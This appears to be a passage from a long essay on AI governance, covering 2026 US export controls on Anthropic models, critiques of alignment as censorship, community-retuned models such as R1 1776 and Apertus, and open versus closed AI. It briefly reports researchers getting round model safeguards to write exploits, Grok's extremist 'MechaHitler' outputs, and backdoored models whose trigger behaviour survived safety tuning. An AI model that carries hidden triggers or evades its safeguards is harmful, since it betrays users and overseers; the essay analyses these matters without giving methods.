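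Lutnick's legal theory was new because the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet he applied the requirement to every foreigner. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to,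 S&P Global (2026) reported.

Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the Mythos restriction on 26 June. He lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which chief executive Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in July. In August it reportedly completed the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

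Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, which published his reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will treat a government request as an order.

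People on the other political side had reached the same view months earlier. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said the vetting was "not voluntary at all" and objected that politically unfavoured companies were having to pull models late on a Friday.

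### How the forecast held up

As Srinivasan predicted, officials in Washington now have a say in when the strongest American models reach the public. He had called the government "schizophrenic" for wanting to beat China while slowing its own companies, and Trump's June order has some of the same tension. It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation, then sets up a classified test for new models. Conner, who distrusts a Republican government as much as Srinivasan distrusted Biden's, warns that an administration could secretly name its own party a "trusted partner" before an election and shut out the opposition.

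Srinivasan was wrong about who would intervene in AI and why. He expected a backlash from "blue America", led by licensed professionals protecting their incomes, and he spoke of Kamala Harris regulating a superintelligence. Instead, a Republican administration took these actions, citing ideological bias, military freedom of action and hacking. None of the actions protects a profession. He could answer that every government wants control, whichever party runs it. That fits the record fairly well, but he would have to give up his account of the motive and much of the reason for sorting American AI into Blue and Red.

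Srinivasan also expected a small safety rule to expand. Instead, Trump repealed it, and Lutnick took two models off the market with one letter citing a 2018 export control law. Defeating every AI safety bill would not have prevented Lutnick's action. A good statute might have helped, and Conner wants Congress to write one that lets a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

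The Pentagon dispute is the most awkward case for Srinivasan. It illustrates his claim that the government cares more about control than safety, because officials punished a company for keeping limits on its model. But he had described technologists who worry about safety as "useful idiots" who would hand power to the state, and in this case a company known for such worries used those limits to refuse the state a power it wanted.

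### Alignment as censorship

Srinivasan's complaint is about who may build and run AI. Other writers, with varying politics, object to alignment itself. Early in Trump's second term, Wang and Göksel published *AI Alignment Is Censorship* in the technology newsletter Reboot. They feared that the administration would press AI companies to comply with its views, and that ChatGPT would therefore soon refuse to help people who needed an abortion.

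Wang and Göksel define censorship as any intentional suppression of content by states or companies. They find it in the text that developers leave out of training, the refusals models learn during tuning, and the system prompts and filters around the finished model. Before the 2024 election, for instance, OpenAI used ChatGPT's system prompt to make it refuse general questions about how to vote. They also see a legal incentive for AI companies to make their models refuse too much. American law largely shields social networks from liability for what their users post, but an AI company may be liable for what its model writes.

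Their definition is too broad to settle much. They accept that censorship is not always objectionable, so one still has to argue about each limit separately. Their observation about the state is more useful. Safety researchers had written a great deal about dangerous models and malicious users, but much less about governments that pressure AI companies. Trump's order on "woke AI" some months later partly confirmed this fear, though it applies to government purchases and does not regulate ChatGPT's answers to the public.

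The lawyer Preston Byrne, who represents American clients against foreign internet regulators, makes a free-speech argument closer to Srinivasan's. *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) responds to Amodei's proposal to slow AI development under supervision, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. Byrne replied that speech, unlike accounting fraud, is a constitutional right, and that American law generally protects writing software as expression. He expects the evaluators to behave like the advertising alliance GARM, which a House committee accused of pressing Twitter to silence Trump. He thinks one could just as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its weights, as a "Second Amendment for AI".

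The comparison with GARM is loose because Amodei's evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents, not decide what users may read. Forcing a company to publish its weights would also require a lot of the state power that Byrne distrusts.

A better reply to both arguments is that some limits address dangers people have already demonstrated. Byrne sees no evidence that AI will wipe out humanity, but the June controls did not depend on that risk. According to the public reports that Mayer Brown summarises, researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's models and could use them to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. The firm questioned much of Lutnick's legal reasoning but thought his fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

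Hacking can be tested in a way that neutrality cannot, because an expert can run the code and see whether it breaks into a system. A test can therefore justify a limit on hacking, but the NSA's benchmark is classified, so the public cannot check whether officials are holding back a dangerous model or punishing a company they dislike.

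## Models that follow a community's own values

The disputes in Washington were about models that nearly everyone shares, but Srinivasan expects people to share fewer of them. On The Cognitive Revolution in December 2023, he said China had spent decades making its own versions of American technology and keeping "root", an administrator's power to change anything. He therefore expected at least an American AI and a Chinese one, then an Indian one, then many more. He also expected people to carry a personal version of their AI god on their phones. Other "tribes", he said, were already funding their own AI and would not bow to Democratic America.

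By 2025 Srinivasan had a more empirical argument. In his essay on polytheistic AI, he observed that many factions had built models of similar ability and none had a huge lead, so he expected a balance of power. But similar ability is little evidence of different values, since five equally strong models could all give the same answer about abortion. That July he discussed the idea on the podcast of his old firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose show notes describe polytheistic views of AI as "shaped by culture and context".

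The proposal had become more modest by June 2026. In the conference talk *Personal, Private, Programmable*, Srinivasan (2026) imagined a laptop that holds its owner's files, cryptographic keys and an open-weight model, and exchanges encrypted messages with a "trusted tribe". His main reason for the tribe was now fraud. He argued that AI makes it hard to tell whether a stranger's message comes from a human, so people will deal with those they already know. He suggested using Chinese or European open models and did not mention retuning them. A tribe that follows this advice gets privacy and a model nobody can cut off, but it also gets whatever values the developer tuned into the model. It would still have to retune the model to get the AI he described in 2023.

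### What a community would have to do

The community first needs a model whose weights it can download. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* points out that open-weight models are not open source. Their developers usually keep the training data private. The weights also have to fit in a computer's memory. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they fill about 671 gigabytes. Rounding them to 4 bits, which is called quantization, halves that, but the result is still far too large for an ordinary laptop. Srinivasan is right that good models run on laptops and even phones, but those models are much smaller than the best open ones.

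Next, the community has to write down its values in a form that can change a model's answers. Developers need sample questions with good answers, or principles for choosing the better of two answers, because an instruction like "Be faithful to our tradition" is too vague. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried using principles in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model on the rules that won broad support.

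Retuning a model can be cheap. Developers often leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones. Labenz gave the example of researchers at Salesforce who connected a language model to a separate vision model by training only a small bridge between them, which took a couple of days of computing. Changing a model's politics can cost even less. In early 2023, David Rozado, whose later tests of political slant came up in connection with Gemini, made a conservative chatbot called RightWingGPT for under $300 by tuning an OpenAI model through the company's paid service.

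Those figures make the proposal look better than it is, because the internet is full of American conservative writing and the model had already been trained on plenty of it. A small people whose history is mostly unwritten, or written in a language with few books online, would have to collect the text first. Srinivasan told Labenz that whoever has a massive, clean set of data in a unique domain "can crush it", but he was talking about companies with millions of users, and few minorities are in that position.

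Then the community has to test whether the model reflects its values without having become worse at other tasks, and pay for the computers that run it. When a better base model comes out, the community has to either keep using a weaker model or redo much of the work.

### Grok and its owner

Srinivasan thought Grok might become Red AI. Musk's company xAI wanted a chatbot that was less deferential to progressive opinion, and in early July 2025 it added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

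xAI deleted posts and removed the line. In an apology four days later, it blamed a separate update that had been live for about 16 hours. By its account, the update had brought back old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it answered. The underlying language model had not changed. If that is right, Grok was partly copying the extremists who were talking to it. As with Google's Vikings, nobody seems to have checked what a general instruction would do in other conversations.

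Grok gives people who dislike ChatGPT an alternative, which has some value, but conservatives as a group did not write its instructions and could not fix them. That same week, Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and showed that it searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI then changed the instructions again. A rival company can add variety to the market without giving any community control over a model. Grok also did not become reliably Red, since it was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test that November.

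### DeepSeek and the limits of retuning

China's rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require them to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's app sometimes began an answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and then deleted it, which suggests a filter separate from the model. People who downloaded the R1 model and ran it themselves avoided the filter, but they still got refusals and official phrasing on many subjects because DeepSeek had trained the model to respond that way.

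The weights were open, so others could retune them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retuned version called R1 1776. Perplexity said that experts had listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and that it had used the list to find 40,000 prompts in several languages and prepared full answers to them. It tested the retuned model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that the model now answered them and was about as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

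This is strong evidence for the practical half of Srinivasan's case, because a company in San Francisco undid much of a government's political tuning within a month. But researchers at Northeastern University, including Can Rager and David Bau, later examined a smaller version of Perplexity's model and found that the retuning was incomplete. The model discussed the forbidden subjects at full precision, but when they compressed it by quantization, some of the refusals came back, in language that followed the Communist Party's line. The retuning had apparently covered up the old behaviour without removing it. A community that wants to run its model on laptops depends on this kind of compression, so it would need to test the compressed model as well as the original.

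Perplexity also chose the 300 subjects, and a group of Chinese dissidents might have chosen different ones. The company named the result after the year of American independence.

### Swiss, Singaporean and Catholic models

Switzerland has come closest to what Srinivasan described. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. They tuned its answers on contested questions using a written charter that draws on Swiss political traditions such as neutrality, consensus and respect for linguistic minorities. They published the weights and training methods, so anyone can inspect or change the model.

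Srinivasan had forecast that independent builders would ignore copyright, but Apertus's Swiss developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to use them, even when the request came after the text had been collected. Although the developers had a public supercomputer with thousands of advanced chips, the larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion weights, was still well behind the leading models.

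Singapore took a cheaper approach. In December 2023, a week before Srinivasan imagined an AI Lee Kuan Yew, its government announced a 70 million Singapore dollar programme to develop language models for South-East Asia's languages and cultures. AI Singapore, the national research programme that develops them, trained its first models itself. It later built on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

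A religious community may not need to retune a model. Magisterium AI, from the company Longbeard, looks up passages in Church documents and cites them when it answers questions about Catholic teaching. This works well for Catholics because the Church has already decided which documents carry authority.

Governments paid for the Swiss and Singaporean models and a company built the Catholic one, whereas Srinivasan had imagined civilizations crowdfunding theirs. He had told Labenz that if you are serious about technology, you "need your own sovereignty", because the law can forbid whatever computers make possible. His residential community, the Network School, had no sovereignty. *Booted from Malaysia, tech guru Balaji Srinivasan finds a new patron* (Ang, 2026) reports that Malaysia forced the school out in 2026 and that it found a new patron in Kazakhstan. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted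 a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) argues that the shutdown showed that would-be digital states still depend on the governments whose land they occupy. Members can carry a model across a border on a laptop, but they can't move a data centre that way, so the larger a community's AI gets, the more the community needs a friendly government.

### Who sets the values, and what dissenters can do

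Members of a community find it hard to agree on its values, even when outsiders can name them easily. An AI Lee Kuan Yew, for example, would have to take a position on press freedom, which Singaporeans disagree about. Somebody has to choose the sample answers, and that person gains the power that critics objected to at Google, over people who may find it harder to switch.

Srinivasan's political writing suggests that a community's founder might choose the model's values. His definition of a network state, which tim.blog (2022) quotes, includes "a recognized founder" and "a consensual government limited by a social smart contract", meaning rules that members accept when they join and that software helps to enforce. The founder's choice would be consistent with this definition as long as everyone had agreed to join. The remedy for disagreement is to leave. *Popups are the new startups* recounts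 that the investor Naval Ravikant spoke of a "right to exit" at Srinivasan's 2024 conference.

Exit works well for adults who recently joined an online group, but much less well for a teenager whose school uses the community's model or a citizen of a country that has banned other models. If the community publishes the weights of its tuned model, dissenters can copy the model and change the parts they object to, which is better than leaving with nothing. They lose that option if the community keeps its weights private, perhaps because it fears mockery or heresy.

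Anthropic took a different approach in the vote it organised in 2023. The participants fell into two groups with noticeably different opinions, and the organisers favoured rules that both groups supported. This protects a minority from rules it hates, but it also tends to drop the most distinctive convictions, which are the reason a religious or political community would want its own model.

### Is AI decentralizing?

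Srinivasan gave three reasons in 2025 for thinking so: there were many AI companies, small teams could do more with AI tools, and good open models kept appearing. In June 2026 he added that open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the American lead over China at two or three months in spring 2026, down from more than a year. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers care a lot about price, so this probably overstates how much the wider public uses Chinese models, but developers are the people who would build a community's AI.

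After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* observed that businesses and governments were speeding up their search for AI that nobody else could switch off.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, sees the opposite trend. *All Watched Over*, his July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Personal computers ended the dominance of mainframes because machines got smaller and cheaper, but the strongest AI systems keep getting bigger, and only a few organisations can pay for the data centres. Barak worries that they could capture most of the economic value. He wants no party to have "a monopoly on intelligence", and he thinks laws and institutions can prevent one.

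The two men are mostly describing different things. Using and retuning AI has become much easier, as Srinivasan says, but only very rich companies and a few states can now afford to train a leading model from scratch. A community can therefore own its copy of a model and still depend on somebody else for the next one. Gupta (2026) notes in *AI's three-body problem* that the open-weight models come mostly from China. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the models on which others build will become the world's AI infrastructure, so it matters who supplies them. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial stake in the question, but Singapore's switch to Qwen illustrates their point.

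If fifty communities retune the same Chinese model, their versions will give different answers about God and government but share the original's gaps in knowledge and security flaws. If Srinivasan's conjecture about "power words" is right, an enemy who finds the words for the shared base might shut down all fifty. A supplier could also plant a weakness. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and later safety tuning did not remove the behaviour. There is no sign that any major supplier has done this, but a community with a few engineers would struggle to rule it out.

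Open models may also improve more slowly if investment in closed ones falls. Srinivasan says open models are so good because their developers are "distilling" the closed ones, which means training on their outputs, but he also thinks the closed companies will struggle to earn back what they spend on computing. Some crypto companies hope to replace that investment by training models on many owners' machines. *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk* describes how one of them, Pluralis, is exploring ways to split a model's weights among participants so that nobody holds the whole. That would be much closer to decentralized AI in Srinivasan's sense than a downloaded Qwen, but it was still experimental.

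### When everybody has a model

Labenz compared this whole programme of making AI small and spreading it widely to posting a pathogen-engineering kit to every home. Srinivasan replied that the American government could not be trusted to do better. That reply did not address the comparison, but he made two arguments elsewhere in the interview that are relevant to it.

Srinivasan's first reassurance is that the human immune system is very good at fighting new viruses. That is true, but he had just blamed a laboratory for a virus that killed millions of people despite their immune systems. His second is that he expects a balance once everybody has a model. This makes sense for rival states or companies, which each have a lot to lose, but it is less reassuring when one person can do harm and everyone else has to prevent it.

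His 2026 talk further weakens the argument. He expects an open-weight equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos, followed by a wave of break-ins. Attackers "only need to win once", he said, so they have the advantage over anyone whose data sits in a public cloud. Everybody would have the same tool, yet one side would still benefit more. He would move people's data to their own machines and to blockchains that have survived years of attacks. This could protect a tribe's notes and messages, but a hospital or a bank has to stay connected to strangers, and moving data offline would not protect anyone from an airborne pathogen.

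Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also expects many powerful AIs and sees benefits in that, including the chance to learn from mistakes before any single system dominates. But he thinks the outcome depends partly on whether cyberwarfare favours attack or defence. He also warns that competition among AIs may erode their values. This should trouble Srinivasan's communities in particular, because a community whose model refuses to deceive or exploit people could lose out to a less scrupulous neighbour and then feel pressure to retune its model.

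Labenz did not oppose open models in general. He said that proliferation had been good so far, and that Meta's release of Llama 2 had helped safety researchers. He was worried about much stronger systems, because their effects are hard to predict and nobody can reverse their release. The Commerce Department got Mythos switched off with one letter, but it could not have done so if people had copies on a million laptops. Srinivasan is drawn to open models because they can't be recalled, which is the same property that worries Labenz.

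Part of this conflict may be avoidable, because a model can follow a community's values without having every dangerous skill. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from a model's training data before training it. The model still lacked this knowledge after they tuned it on 300 million tokens of such text, and its general abilities did not noticeably suffer. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Hacking knowledge will be harder to filter out, because it overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to write and repair programs.
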